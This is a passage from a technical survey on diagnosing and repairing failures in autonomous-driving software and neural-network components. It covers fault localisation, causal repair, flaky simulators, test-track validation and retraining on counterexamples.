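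In one real bug, Apollo stayed behind a nearly stationary vehicle that it had room to overtake. Perception and planning were working as intended. The fault was in the prediction module, where a filter was supposed to keep nearby vehicles in their lanes in Apollo's forecasts. One of the filter's conditions was too broad, so it discarded the correct forecast, and staying behind was reasonable given the forecasts the planner received. The fix was one extra condition in ordinary code, which is a reason to check such code before retraining a neighboring network.

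Zheng and colleagues tested HINT on 63 injected faults and 9 real ones. On the real faults, HINT identified the right module in 8 cases and had the correct class (a unit of code) among its first five suggestions in 7. A general coding agent with the same recordings, documents and code had the correct class in its first five in 5 cases, and a difference of two faults is encouraging at best. On the injected faults, HINT had the correct class in its first five suggestions 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the agent when it also had HINT's diagnostic scripts. The paper reports inconsistent figures for how often HINT's first suggestion was right on the real faults, with 22.2% (two cases) in one table and 44.4% (four cases) in another.

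HINT assumes that each failure has a single dominant faulty module. This assumption doesn't hold when replacing either of two modules would prevent the failure, or when both must be replaced. The tests also excluded failures that appeared more than 5 seconds after the fault took effect.

Neither ACAV nor HINT was tested on faults in perception, the module that most often contains the camera network. ACAV has no category for these faults, and Zheng and colleagues say they would need reproducible perception failures with reliable annotations. ROCAS traced four of its accident types to perception, but it could suggest repairs for only two, both of which changed the braking threshold. For a suspected perception error, the replacement test is simpler and gives better evidence.

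Some newer cars use a single network to turn camera images into driving commands. ROCAS can still find the triggering object in such a system, but it can't identify a responsible module or setting. The replacement test is also of little use, because replacing the network replaces the whole driving system.

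## Which behaviours of a neural network caused the violation?

An engineer who has traced a crash to a neural network can list the network's wrong answers, but many of them will have done no harm. Suppose a car approaches a parked van at 20 m/s from 60 m away and brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as the network detects the van. To stop 5 m short, the car must start braking at least 30 m away. The network can therefore miss the van in every picture for the first 1.5 seconds without causing a violation.

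### Perception errors that can matter

Dreossi and colleagues use their two imaginary classifiers to define the scenes in which an error could matter. If $U^{+}$ is the set of scenes in which the system meets the requirement with the always-right classifier, and $U^{-}$ the set in which it does so with the always-wrong one, the "region of uncertainty" is

$$U^{+} \setminus U^{-}$$

For the braking car, suppose each run lasts 5 s. At speed $v$ the car needs $v^2/16$ metres to stop, and without braking it covers $5v$ metres. It must stay 5 m from the van, so the region contains the starting gaps $d$ for which

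$$\frac{v^2}{16} + 5 \;\le\; d \;<\; 5v + 5$$

At 20 m/s, the network's perception can affect whether the car passes only at gaps from 30 to 105 m. Below 30 m the car fails even with perfect perception, so retraining the network can't help. From 105 m upwards it passes even if it never detects the van.

One program then analyses the network alone, within the region. It describes each picture by a few parameters, samples their values systematically, and fits a simple approximation that predicts where the network will be wrong. A second program, an STL falsifier called Breach, simulates the whole system with the errors found by the first. If none leads to a violation, Breach updates the region and the search continues until it finds a counterexample or runs out of resources. Dreossi and colleagues tested this method on emergency braking with several networks, including the image classifiers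 AlexNet and Inception-v3, and on a car in Udacity's driving simulator.

A car can be safe at both extremes and still fail in between. Suppose there is debris on the road that the car could either steer around or drive over safely. The car is safe whether the network always detects the debris or never does, so the scene lies outside the region. But if the network detects the debris and then stops detecting it, the car might abandon the manoeuvre halfway and hit a barrier.

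A counterexample from this method includes a perception error and a full simulation in which the system fails, but it doesn't show which errors were necessary for the failure. If the network misses the van in forty consecutive pictures, perhaps only the last ten mattered. For a neural network that steers or brakes, the errors can't even be listed, because nobody has a correct command to compare each output with.

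### Causal repair on four cells

In *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023) ask which of the network's outputs would have to change for the run to pass, so they do not need the correct answers. They treat the network as a table of inputs and outputs and search it for an actual cause, as the obstacle searches did with objects on a track.

Since the network's inputs and outputs are continuous, the method divides both into cells. It shrinks the cells until the network maps each input cell into a single output cell, and until a simplified controller that always outputs the centre of that output cell still violates the requirement. Each input cell then becomes a variable whose value is its output cell.

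In this example, a controller sets the braking from the gap alone. The car starts 45 m from the van at 19.5 m/s and must not come closer than 5 m. There are four input cells and five possible braking levels: 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 m/s².

| Gap | Original braking | First version that passes | After stepping back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45–35 m | 0 | 6 | **2** |
| 35–25 m | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 25–15 m | 6 | 8 | 6 |
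| 15–5 m | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Result | still at 4.5 m/s when 5 m away | stops 11.2 m away | stops 6.2 m away |

Braking at $a$ for 10 m lowers the square of the speed by $20a$. The square starts at about 380, so the four levels must add up to just over 19 to bring it to zero. The original levels add up to only 18.

The search tries random tables until one passes, which is quick here because 190 of the 625 possible tables pass. It then moves the passing table back towards the original, one level at a time, and keeps each step if the car still passes. In the first row, it can lower the braking from 6 to 4 and then to 2, but not to 0. In the second and third rows, it can restore the original levels. The remaining difference from the original table shows that the violation happened because the controller didn't brake between 45 and 35 m, and the repair is to brake at 2 m/s² there.

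Lu and colleagues replace each variable with a series of true-or-false statements, such as "the braking is at least 2" and "the braking is at least 4", so that larger changes alter more statements. Changing the first row from 0 to 6 alters three statements, while changing it from 0 to 2 alters one. A minimal cause is then a minimal set of altered statements, so the method selects the smaller of two repairs to the same cell.

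One more level of braking in the second or third row would also have prevented the violation, so each of the first three cells is a cause by itself. The method reports one of them, depending on the random table and the order of the steps. An engineer who wants to know whether the car braked too late or too gently should run the search several times.

### What the method guarantees

Any repair the method finds works in the simulator from that starting state, because the method has simulated it. Lu and colleagues also claim to prove that the changed outputs are an actual cause, but this claim is less secure. It requires that no smaller part of the change would have been enough.

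The paper's pseudocode goes through the table only once, which can leave unnecessary changes. If the first passing table in the example had been 0, 8, 8, 4, the program couldn't have lowered the second or third level, because the total was already only 20. It would then have raised the last level to its original 8 and stopped at 0, 8, 8, 8, even though the second level could now have gone back to 4. Repeating the pass until nothing changes, as the paper's text describes, fixes this case. It still misses cases where two changes are harmless to undo together but not separately. According to the proof, the random search would have returned a smaller change if one existed, but that search stops at the first table that passes.

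If no random table passes, the method can only make a statistical statement. To conclude with confidence $1-\alpha$ that at most a share $p$ of all tables would pass, it needs

$$N = \left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right) z^2$$

failures in a row, where $z$ is the $1-\alpha/2$ quantile of the normal distribution. For $p = 0.001$ and 95% confidence, this is 3,838 simulations. Lu and colleagues interpret such a result as a sign that the cause lies elsewhere, in the environment, in another component, or in this component together with another. They concede that a tiny share of an enormous number of tables can still be a lot of tables. A good controller is a very unusual table, so random sampling can easily miss it. For clearing a component, the replacement test with a trusted controller gives better evidence.

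The method depends on several assumptions:

- The simulator is exact and deterministic, and the run always starts from the same state.
- The engineer already suspects this component.
- The component is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Otherwise the method might never find cells small enough to have one output each.
- A sufficiently small change to the component doesn't alter the verdict.

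The last two are mild for most neural networks. The first is much more demanding, since even repeated runs of CARLA can differ.

### The mountain car

Lu and colleagues tested causal repair on the mountain car, a small standard benchmark for learned controllers. A weak car starts at rest in a valley and has to back up one slope to gain enough momentum to climb the other. The controller, a small neural network, receives the position and velocity and outputs a force between −1 and 1. The requirement is

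$$\lozenge_{t<110}\,(position \ge 0.45)$$

and the car violated it from its usual starting point at −0.5.

The division produced 18 position intervals and 14 velocity intervals, giving 252 input cells, along with 20 output cells. The random search found three tables that passed, and all three repairs got the car to its target in time. Stepping back from the first table took 1,231 operations and about two and a half hours. A binary-search version took 880 operations and 83 minutes. In both cases, simulation took nearly all the time.

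The first repair changed 153 of the 252 cells. Lu and colleagues conclude that the controller's outputs in those 153 cells were the cause, but that set can't be minimal. The car has fewer than 110 time steps to reach its target and is in only one cell at each step, so the repaired run never visited at least 43 of the changed cells. Restoring the original outputs in those cells would not have changed the run. An engineer can remove them from the set without further simulation by recording which cells the repaired run visits.

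Even without them, the explanation would probably be long. An engineer would find "The controller pushed too weakly to the left at the start" more useful than a map of cells. Ranking the decisions first might shorten the explanation. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues rank a learned policy's decisions using a version of spectrum-based fault localisation that treats the policy as a black box. They conjecture that only a few decisions in a run do better than a simple default action. If that also holds for failing runs, a causal search could start with those few instead of sampling all 252 cells at random.

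Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the repair may also fail from other starting points. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and Sokolsky, 2023), a follow-up by part of the same group, addresses this problem. It adjusts the network's parameters by simulated annealing, a random search that accepts some changes that make the result worse early on. A barrier protects the starting states from which the controller already succeeds, while the search repairs as many of the others as it can. The repaired controllers had higher average robustness than those from the methods used for comparison.

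Other methods differ in what they change. *AutoRepair* (2023) looks for the smallest change to the sequence of commands in one failing run and uses the corrected run to repair the network. The sequence has one command per step, so this search avoids the cells that the car never visits. However, correcting the command at second 4 doesn't determine what the controller should do in the same situation at another time. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) presents ReachECO, which starts from a failed attempt to prove the system safe by reachability analysis, which calculates all the states the system could reach. ReachECO turns the failure into constraints on the controller's actions and adds a small patch that enforces them, much as chip designers correct a finished circuit without redesigning it. This could cover a range of starting states, but it needs a mathematical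 model of the physics, whereas causal repair needs only a simulator.

### Suspicious neurons

An engineer can look for the part of the network that produces the outputs instead of changing the outputs themselves. *DeepFault* (2019) applies spectrum-based fault localisation to neurons. It counts how often each neuron was active and inactive when the network was right and when it was wrong. These counts can differ because neurons, unlike whole components, are not all active every time.

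DeepFault needs to know whether each answer was right, which rules out controllers. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation*, use the verdict on the whole run instead. Their tool, Tactical, monitors an STL requirement, notes when each violation begins, and checks which neurons were active before that moment. In a passing run it checks the full length. It then scores each neuron with a formula such as Tarantula. They tried eight definitions of "active":

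| A neuron counts as active if, at some point, its output | Average score |
|---|---|
| rises by more than a threshold within a short interval | 0.21 |
| exceeds a threshold | 0.20 |
| rises steadily for an interval | 0.19 |
| stays above a threshold for an interval | 0.19 |
| is among the highest in its layer | 0.18 |
| falls by more than a threshold within an interval | 0.18 |
| stays among the highest in its layer for an interval | 0.17 |
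| falls steadily for an interval | 0.17 |
| *(neurons chosen at random)* | 0.10 |

*Average over twelve combinations of a controller and a requirement*

The score is an area under a curve. It seems to be the average share of faulty neurons found by lists of up to a fifth of all neurons, because random choice would then score about 10%, as it does. If so, the best definition finds 21% on average, so Tactical finds about twice as many faulty neurons as random choice but still misses most of them on lists of this length. The definitions' scores differ much less from each other than from the score of random choice.

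The experiments used four simulated systems: adaptive cruise control, engine fuel control, a water tank and a steam condenser. The controllers had three or four hidden layers with 5 to 15 neurons each. Lyu and colleagues made faulty versions by replacing one to three weights with random values from the network's normal range, and kept those that passed between 10% and 90% of 100 tests. They used 716 of the resulting 3,504 faulty controllers to tune the definitions and the other 2,788 for the results above.

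On one of the steam condenser's controllers, three of the definitions score exactly the same, slightly below random choice. Perhaps all three counted every neuron as active in every run, which would leave no basis for ranking them. The comparison is also uneven, because a neuron has less time to become active before a violation than in a full passing run.

Lyu and colleagues then used a search program to adjust all the weights of the suspicious neurons in 18 faulty controllers. Twelve had artificial faults and had passed 12% to 85% of their tests, while six were poorly trained and had passed 53% to 89%. All 18 passed every test afterwards. That is encouraging, but the search optimised the same pass rate that they report as the result, and they report no comparison with adjusting randomly chosen neurons. A search that can change many weights at once might succeed with other neurons too.

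This matters most for the controllers with real faults. An injected fault has a known location, but training sets all the weights together, so a poorly trained network may not have a few neurons that can usefully be called faulty.

*SpectAcle* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a related tool that works with weights rather than neurons. It calculates how strongly each weight affects each command and compares this between passing and failing runs. One version treats all commands before the violation equally, and another gives more importance to those just before it. The second seems reasonable when mistakes take effect quickly, but it would give too little importance to an early mistake, such as the missing braking between 45 and 35 m. Lyu and colleagues report that SpectAcle found most of the faults in 6,067 faulty versions of 13 systems.

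SpectAcle assumes that the controller is responsible for every violation, so an engineer should run the replacement test first. If weak brakes caused the crashes, the tool would still produce a ranked list of weights. A repair program can use such a list to decide where to search, but an engineer can't learn from it that the car brakes too late.

Tactical leaves out perception networks on the grounds that engineers can test and debug them in isolation. Such testing can find a network's errors, but it doesn't show which of them endanger the car.

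### Grouping perception errors by heatmap

A perception network may make hundreds of errors on its test images, and looking at each one takes a long time. HUDD, developed by Fahmy, Pastore, Briand and colleagues, groups the errors so that an engineer has to inspect only a few images from each group. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) introduced the method.

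HUDD starts with the test images that the network mislabelled or, if its output is a number, those where its error exceeded a set limit. For each image, it computes heatmaps using layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the network's output and scores every neuron by its contribution to that output. For a network that estimates where a person is looking, a heatmap of the image might highlight the pupil and part of the eyelid.

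The method then measures the distance between every two heatmaps $H_a$ and $H_b$ from the same layer:

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_i \bigl(H_a(i) - H_b(i)\bigr)^2}$$

where $i$ runs over the neurons. A clustering program starts with each image in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups. HUDD does this separately for each layer, since images that look alike to an early layer may not do so to a late one.

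HUDD is based on the idea that errors with the same cause should involve the same neurons in similar ways. In tests with simulated images, the images in a cluster had similar values for some of the simulator's parameters, even though HUDD hadn't used those parameters to form the clusters. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) reports that the clusters have helped reveal gaps in the training set, missing output classes, and limits in what the simulator could control. One gap was a lack of images in which the gaze was near the border between two directions.

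Unlike learning rules from error tables, clustering does not require anyone to record the relevant feature in advance. For example, if the aircraft's shadow affected TaxiNet in a consistent way, HUDD might have grouped the pictures containing the shadow. A person would still have had to recognise what those pictures had in common.

The 2022 work automates that last step with a tool called SEDE. SEDE uses a simulator to generate images that belong to a cluster and describes them by constraints on the simulator's parameters. For a gaze network, a constraint might be a range of head angles. An engineer can use the description to generate more images, or change one parameter to see whether the errors stop. But like a rule from an error table, the description can include only features that the simulator controls, so it might again give a time of day instead of the shadow.

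*Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (2022) gives two practical objections to HUDD. Companies often buy networks that they can't modify, which prevents them from calculating heatmaps, and comparing heatmaps takes a lot of computation when layers have thousands of neurons. With 500 error images, for instance, each layer requires computing 124,750 distances. The paper instead clusters features extracted from the images themselves. This works with any network, but it may group images that look similar even though the network fails on them for different reasons. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) compares a range of such pipelines.

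A cluster is only a plausible explanation of the errors in it, and those errors may all be harmless. To explain violations, an engineer should cluster only the errors that cause them in the closed loop. Compositional falsification can find such errors, though it would have to find many counterexamples.

### Inputs and outputs, or the inside of the network

| Method | What it needs | What it can establish | Camera images |
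|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional falsification | A simulator and the network's answers | That a run with these errors violates the requirement | Yes, through scene parameters |
| Causal repair | A deterministic simulator and the network's outputs | That changing these outputs makes this run pass | Not directly |
| Tactical and SpectAcle | Neuron outputs or weights, with many passing and failing runs | An association between neurons or weights and violations | Tested only on controllers |
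| HUDD | Neuron outputs and known errors | That the network processed these images similarly | Yes |

Methods that use only inputs and outputs can test a cause by changing an output and rerunning the simulation. Internal methods, as used here, mostly show only an association. They could also test a cause by altering a suspicious neuron and rerunning the simulation. Lyu and colleagues' repair experiment comes close to this, but it changes many weights at once.

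Causal repair can't handle raw images because there would be too many input cells. Even dividing each pixel of a 10 by 10 picture into just "dark" and "bright" would give $2^{100}$ cells, more than $10^{30}$. Neuron counting scales better, but the largest network in the Tactical study had 1,800 weights, compared with about 60 million parameters in AlexNet.

Semantic features offer a way round this problem, although Lu and colleagues tested only a controller with two inputs. An engineer could divide the ranges of the true gap and the hour into, say, twelve cells and treat the network's estimates in each cell as one variable. The simulator would then supply the true gap in some cells and keep the network's estimate in the others. Because the correct output is known, the search only has to decide which cells to correct, and twelve cells give 4,096 combinations, far fewer than the number of possible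 tables. Correcting the estimates between 30 and 40 m at dusk might be enough to avert the crash, and an engineer could then look up the pictures that produced those estimates.

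## Do explanations hold outside the simulator, and do they help engineers repair the system?

In much of the evidence in the preceding sections, an engineer changes something about a failing run, simulates it again, and the failure disappears. This explains a crash on a real road only if the change caused the failure to disappear and the real car fails for the same reason as the simulated one. Neither condition is safe to assume, because driving simulators often give different results when an unchanged scene is rerun, and when researchers ran simulated failure scenarios on a test track, the car failed for different reasons in different runs of the same test.

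### The same test with different results

A test is flaky if it passes in some runs and fails in others with nothing changed. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) reran randomly generated tests in five driving set-ups, three using the CARLA simulator and two using BeamNG. Between 1% and 74% of the tests changed verdict, and the share exceeded 6% in four of the five set-ups for at least one requirement. In one CARLA scene, the car avoided the bicycle ahead in one run and hit it in the next, and both runs looked realistic. In another scene, the car drove normally in the first run, but in a later run it left the road, entered a car park and crashed into a building. An engineer might dismiss that crash as a simulator error, but could not tell from the two bicycle runs which one is correct.

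To try to isolate the simulator's contribution, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, froze the weights of a driving network and ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each. The number of traffic violations varied between runs in 40 scenarios, or 31%. Not all of these variations change the test verdict, since a car that runs one red light in one run and two in another fails both times. But some differences were drastic. At one four-way stop, the car got stuck facing a red car in some runs, and in others it drove through safely, hit the red car, or hit both the red car and a motorcyclist.

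They suspect that tiny differences in position grow into different behaviour. Floating-point addition can give slightly different results when the order of the terms changes, and a simulator that runs many tasks at once may not always finish them in the same order. In the most variable scenario, though, the car did the same thing every time. A bug let it drive through a street barrier, and CARLA counted from zero to five collisions per run. Comparing the cars' paths across reruns would distinguish this kind of counting error from a real difference in driving.

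Osikowicz and colleagues may be too quick to conclude that the driving network didn't contribute to the variation. *VLG-Drive* (2026), which presents a driving model, attributes differences between reruns to graphics-processor calculations that don't repeat exactly. These discrepancies shift the first planned path by a few centimetres, and the control loop amplifies the shift. Freezing a network's weights wouldn't remove the discrepancies if they arise in the network's own calculations. The score of a single run varied with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points on the same model of processor, but the average over all the rerun scenarios moved by only 0.4 points. A pattern learned from hundreds of runs may therefore be sound even if the explanation of one crash in the same simulator is not.

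The point at which reruns start to differ also matters. In *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026), five CARLA runs with the same scene and random seed gave two driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2, although the runs matched exactly until a collision. An explanation of that collision would hold across the reruns, but an explanation of the final score would not. At the four-way stop, by contrast, the runs diverged before any collision.

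MetaDrive was much more repeatable than CARLA. Osikowicz and colleagues ran 200 scenarios ten times each, and even the vehicles' paths were identical, as long as the environment was reinitialised before each scenario. The comparison is imperfect because the MetaDrive tests used a different driving network and simpler traffic. Still, it suggests that Yaacov and colleagues' obstacle rankings in MetaDrive are less affected by variation between runs than similar rankings in CARLA would be.

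Some of the variation between runs comes from the system being debugged. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that 30 runs of the same simulation differed even without sensor noise, partly because the solver in the car's motion controller doesn't always return the same answer. A real car with that solver would vary too, so an engineer who replaced it with a repeatable one for debugging might remove the failure along with the variation.

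### How many reruns a comparison needs

Suppose the crash beside the billboard happens in 80% of unchanged reruns. If the billboard is harmless, removing it will still produce a safe run one time in five, so a single safe rerun proves little. Five safe runs in a row would happen by chance with probability

$$0.2^5 = 0.00032$$

or about 0.03%, which is good evidence that removing the billboard matters.

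That calculation applies only to an edit chosen in advance. As with the obstacle searches, someone who tries hundreds of edits will find some that avert the crash by chance.

The engineer also needs to know the 80%, but a falsification search gives a misleading first impression of it. The search keeps the runs with the worst scores, so it favours scenes that happened to turn out badly. Amini and colleagues compared running each random test once with running it several times and keeping the worst score. Repeating the tests revealed between 12 and 888 more failures. Some of the tests behind those failures presumably pass most of the time. If a scene fails in only one run out of ten, removing the billboard, repainting it or changing nothing will seem to prevent the crash in nine reruns out of ten. Engineers should therefore rerun the unchanged scene several times before they test any changes.

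Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking a simulator before an experiment by running at least 30 scenarios ten times each, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes per run. Ten runs may not be enough to show that an individual scenario fails intermittently, because one that fails 10% of the time has a 35% chance of passing all ten.

An edit can also make a crash less likely without preventing it. If it lowers the failure rate from 80% to 50%, ten reruns of each version would typically show eight failures against five, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time even if the edit had no effect. With thirty reruns of each, the typical result is 24 against 15, which just passes the usual 5% significance threshold.

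Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test is flaky, with F1 scores of 82% to 96% in three set-ups. This could save reruns of stable scenes, but it doesn't provide the failure rate needed for the calculations above. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) instead excluded flaky tests from its dataset, which removed 1% to 5% of the tests. For debugging this seems a mistake, because the excluded tests are probably the ones closest to the boundary between passing and failing, where a small disturbance can change the result.

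### Shrinking a failure that only sometimes happens

Delta debugging has to judge whether each shortened version of a failing input still fails. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, replace the single verdict with a comparison of thirty runs. They first group the original input's failures by type, since one input can fail in several ways, and keep the most common type. A shortened input has to pass two statistical tests. Fisher's exact test compares how often the original and shortened inputs produce that type of failure, and the Mann-Whitney test compares the failures' characteristics.

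One of the two systems is a small wheeled robot that a neural network steers around a track using camera images. To shorten the test, the method starts the robot further along the track. In the example, the robot leaves the track at the 17th of 20 recorded positions. The method tests a start from the 9th position, then the 13th, and eventually selects the 14th. The other system is a program that assigns lifts to passengers, tested on full days of real traffic with 3,105 to 6,558 passengers.

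Simulating every candidate thirty times would take too long, so a faster version simulates each shorter input once and provisionally accepts it if the failure looks typical. It does the thirty runs only when that single run doesn't reproduce the failure, or to confirm the final answer. If the confirmation fails, it returns to a longer input. The faster version had a lower median running time in all nine tests (six for the lifts and three for the robot), although the difference was statistically significant in only three of them.

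The shortened inputs reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals did. With the faster version, the median reproduction rate was 100% on two of the robot's tracks and above 80% on the third. Valle and colleagues suggest that a long run accumulates random disturbances unrelated to the failure. For example, if there is a 1% chance each second of a disturbance that leads the robot away from the failure, a 100-second run reaches the failure 37% of the time and a 10-second run 90% of the time. Selection may also account for part of the improvement, because the procedure rejects shorter inputs that reproduce the failure less often.

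This helps with later debugging. If a scene fails in 40% of runs, an engineer needs ten safe reruns in a row after an edit before the chance of seeing them without a real fix drops below 1%. If a shortened version fails in 95% of runs, two safe reruns are enough, and each takes less time.

The method treats the absence of a significant difference in the Mann-Whitney test as a sign that two failures are the same, but with few failures to compare, the test could easily miss a real difference. Valle and colleagues make the same point when they compare their algorithms with each other. The method's example also restarts the robot from a recorded position and heading, with no mention of its speed. That may be harmless for a slow robot, but a car at 20 m/s would need its speed restored as well.

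### From the simulator to a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, built a digital copy of a test site in California. They ran the Apollo driving software both in the copy and in a real Lincoln MKZ at the site. In the test, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. A Scenic program varied when the pedestrian starts walking, how far it gets before it hesitates, and how long it hesitates. The centres of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 m apart throughout. At the real site, a motorised platform moved a dummy along the same path.

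VerifAI simulated 1,294 cases, of which about 2% failed. The team selected seven for the track.

| Result in simulation | Test cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Passed, with failing cases nearby | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Passed, with only safe cases nearby | 2 | 5 | 0 |

If the 23 runs were independent, a difference at least as large as 5 of 8 versus 1 of 15 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Runs of the same case aren't really independent, and the tests covered only one manoeuvre by one car, but the simulator evidently predicted which tests were dangerous.

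The simulator predicted the distances between the car and the dummy poorly. In one case the car stayed 4.78 m away in simulation but anywhere from 3.4 to 14.4 m away on the track. In the one unexpected failure, it came within 1.94 m of the dummy instead of the simulated 5.85 m. Part of the error came from the equipment, because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. The team therefore simulated four runs five times each, using the actual timings from the track recordings. Averaged over a run, the simulated path differed from the real one by 0.9 to 1.4, on a scale that combines metres and seconds. Repeated simulations differed from each other by only 0.2 to 0.4, so random variation accounts for a small part of the gap. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't model a slight uphill slope accurately.

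Fremont and colleagues replayed the car's recordings of the six unsafe track runs to find the causes. They attributed four to planning, with Apollo alternating between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. A fifth was a prediction failure, in which Apollo expected the pedestrian to walk around the car. In the sixth, the only collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The six runs came from two test cases. One produced the collision and a planning failure, and the other produced the prediction failure and the remaining planning failures.

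A simulated failure can therefore recur on the real car for a different reason. An engineer who had traced the simulated failure to planning and repaired the planner might still have seen the car hit the dummy, because perception had missed the dummy. However, the evidence for these causes is weaker than the evidence for the failures, because Fremont and colleagues inferred the causes from the replays without replacing any component, and they call them hypotheses. They list causes only for the track runs, so readers can't compare them with the causes in simulation.

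Testing a suspected cause properly on a track would take a lot of work. Eight people needed half a day to set up this scenario, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes. Thirty runs with the suspected cause and thirty without would take another 10 to 15 hours.

Running the same test in a second simulator is a cheaper check. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) notes that the same scenario can give inconsistent results in different simulators, and builds on the idea that tests are more reliable when two simulators agree on them. Comparing simulators should expose a failure caused by a quirk of one of them, but it won't help if both leave out the same thing, such as the slope of the road. To check the explanation as well as the failure, the engineer should see whether the same edit prevents the crash in both simulators.

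Engineers can also test an explanation by replacing part of the simulator. The 2026 study of simulation fidelity keeps the motion controller and its settings fixed while switching between models of the car's dynamics. If a crash disappears with a more accurate tyre model, for instance, an explanation based on the simpler model is doubtful. The study omits sensor noise from these runs, which reduces the standard deviation between repetitions by a factor of 2.8, so an engineer would need about one eighth as many runs to estimate an average equally precisely. But runs without sensor noise can't reveal failures that depend on it.

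### Retraining on counterexamples

When a neural network is at fault, engineers usually repair it by adding the images it got wrong, called counterexamples, to its training set. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) compared this method with classical augmentation, which adds altered copies of existing images, and found that adding counterexamples was effective for a network that detects cars. The search method affects which counterexamples the network learns from. Dreossi and colleagues report that passive samplers are suited to producing varied counterexamples, while active samplers efficiently produce similar ones. Similar images may correct one weakness thoroughly, but they are more likely to distort the training set.

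A network can classify images more accurately without making the car safe, because accuracy is an average over many images and the outcome of a braking manoeuvre may depend on only a few. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018) added misclassified images to the training set of a network in an emergency-braking system, then retrained it with two different loss functions. Both retrained networks reached about 92% accuracy on validation images. In the closed loop, neither prevented the car from hitting the obstacle in the difficult scenes the paper had identified.

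The collisions did happen at lower speed, because the car detected the obstacle earlier. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 8 m/s². If it starts braking 20 m before the van instead of 15 m, it hits the van at 8.9 m/s instead of 12.6 m/s, with half the kinetic energy. Neither the pass rate nor the robustness of "the gap is always at least 5 m" reflects this improvement, since any run that ends in contact fails with a robustness of −5. To measure such partial repairs, engineers also have to record the impact speed.

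Even when retraining makes the system safer, the explanation may not be the reason, as TaxiNet's retraining on ordinary scenes showed. A fair test would compare the retrained network with one retrained on the same number of new images chosen without the explanation.

### What a repair breaks

Retraining can make a network worse, as it did when the TaxiNet team added images of only the runway crossing. A repair can also cause new failures while raising the overall pass rate. Suppose a car's controller passes 900 of 1,000 scenes, and a repair fixes 60 of the 100 failures but makes the car crash in 40 scenes where it was safe before. The pass rate still rises from 90% to 92%. Engineers should therefore count repaired and newly broken scenes separately.

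In a flaky simulator, some scenes that a repair seems to break will have failed by chance. If 100 scenes each fail half the time regardless of the controller, testing the same controller twice will show about 25 scenes changing from pass to fail and about 25 from fail to pass. Engineers can test the old controller twice to estimate how many changes to expect from chance alone.

Lu and colleagues' barrier and ReachECO's patches are meant to repair a controller without breaking what already works, but they need a list of good starting states or a mathematical model of the physics. Nobody can list all the images that a camera-based neural network handles correctly, so engineers have to rely on regression tests, which rerun scenes the network used to pass.

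Regression tests can only detect damage in the situations they include, which was the weakness of those used for ROCAS. They can also miss rare damage by chance. If a repair broke 1% of the scenes that used to pass, a random sample of 300 of those scenes would include no broken ones about 5% of the time.

### Engineers and language models

The results given earlier for causal repair, Tactical and DeCaF measure the tools' output, which an engineer still has to act on. Bartocci and colleagues tried CPSDebug on several faults and usage scenarios and also collected direct feedback from engineers. They concluded from both that the tool can effectively help with debugging.

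Feedback of this sort can show that engineers find the output understandable and would like to use it, but not that they find the fault sooner or find the right one. Siu and colleagues' participants were overconfident, which is a reason to interpret such feedback carefully.

In a controlled study, experimenters would give engineers failures with known faults, provide the tool's explanation for half of them, and record how long each diagnosis took and whether it was correct. Some explanations should be deliberately wrong, to test whether the engineers notice. A learned component needs a different kind of planted fault from ordinary code. For example, the experimenters could leave all dusk scenes out of a network's training set and see whether the engineers identify the omission.

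Language models make such checks more necessary because they can write a fluent explanation whether or not it is true. HINT checks explanations against the recorded messages and can rule out those that contradict them, but showing that the failure would not have happened without the suspected fault requires a rerun.

To test an explanation, the engineer has to turn it into an edit to the simulated scene with a predicted result. For example, if the car braked late because the low sun hid the van, it should stop in time when the sun is higher and the brightness of the scene stays the same. A language model could propose both the edit and the prediction, and running the simulator would then show whether the prediction holds.

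The earlier calculations apply here too. If the unchanged scene passes in 20% of reruns, and a model offers ten wrong explanations that the engineer tests with one rerun each, the chance that at least one appears to be confirmed is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

A tool that keeps proposing explanations until one survives a rerun will nearly always end up with one, whether or not it is right.

### How researchers score explanations

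| Measure | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Number of obstacles, or share of the run removed | A small explanation can be wrong |
| Simulation cost | Simulated runs or hours per explanation | Often leaves out the reruns that a flaky simulator requires |
| Reproduction rate | Share of reruns in which a shortened test fails as before | Doesn't show what in the test caused the failure |
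| Agreement with injected faults | Whether the planted fault is among the first five suggestions | Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones |
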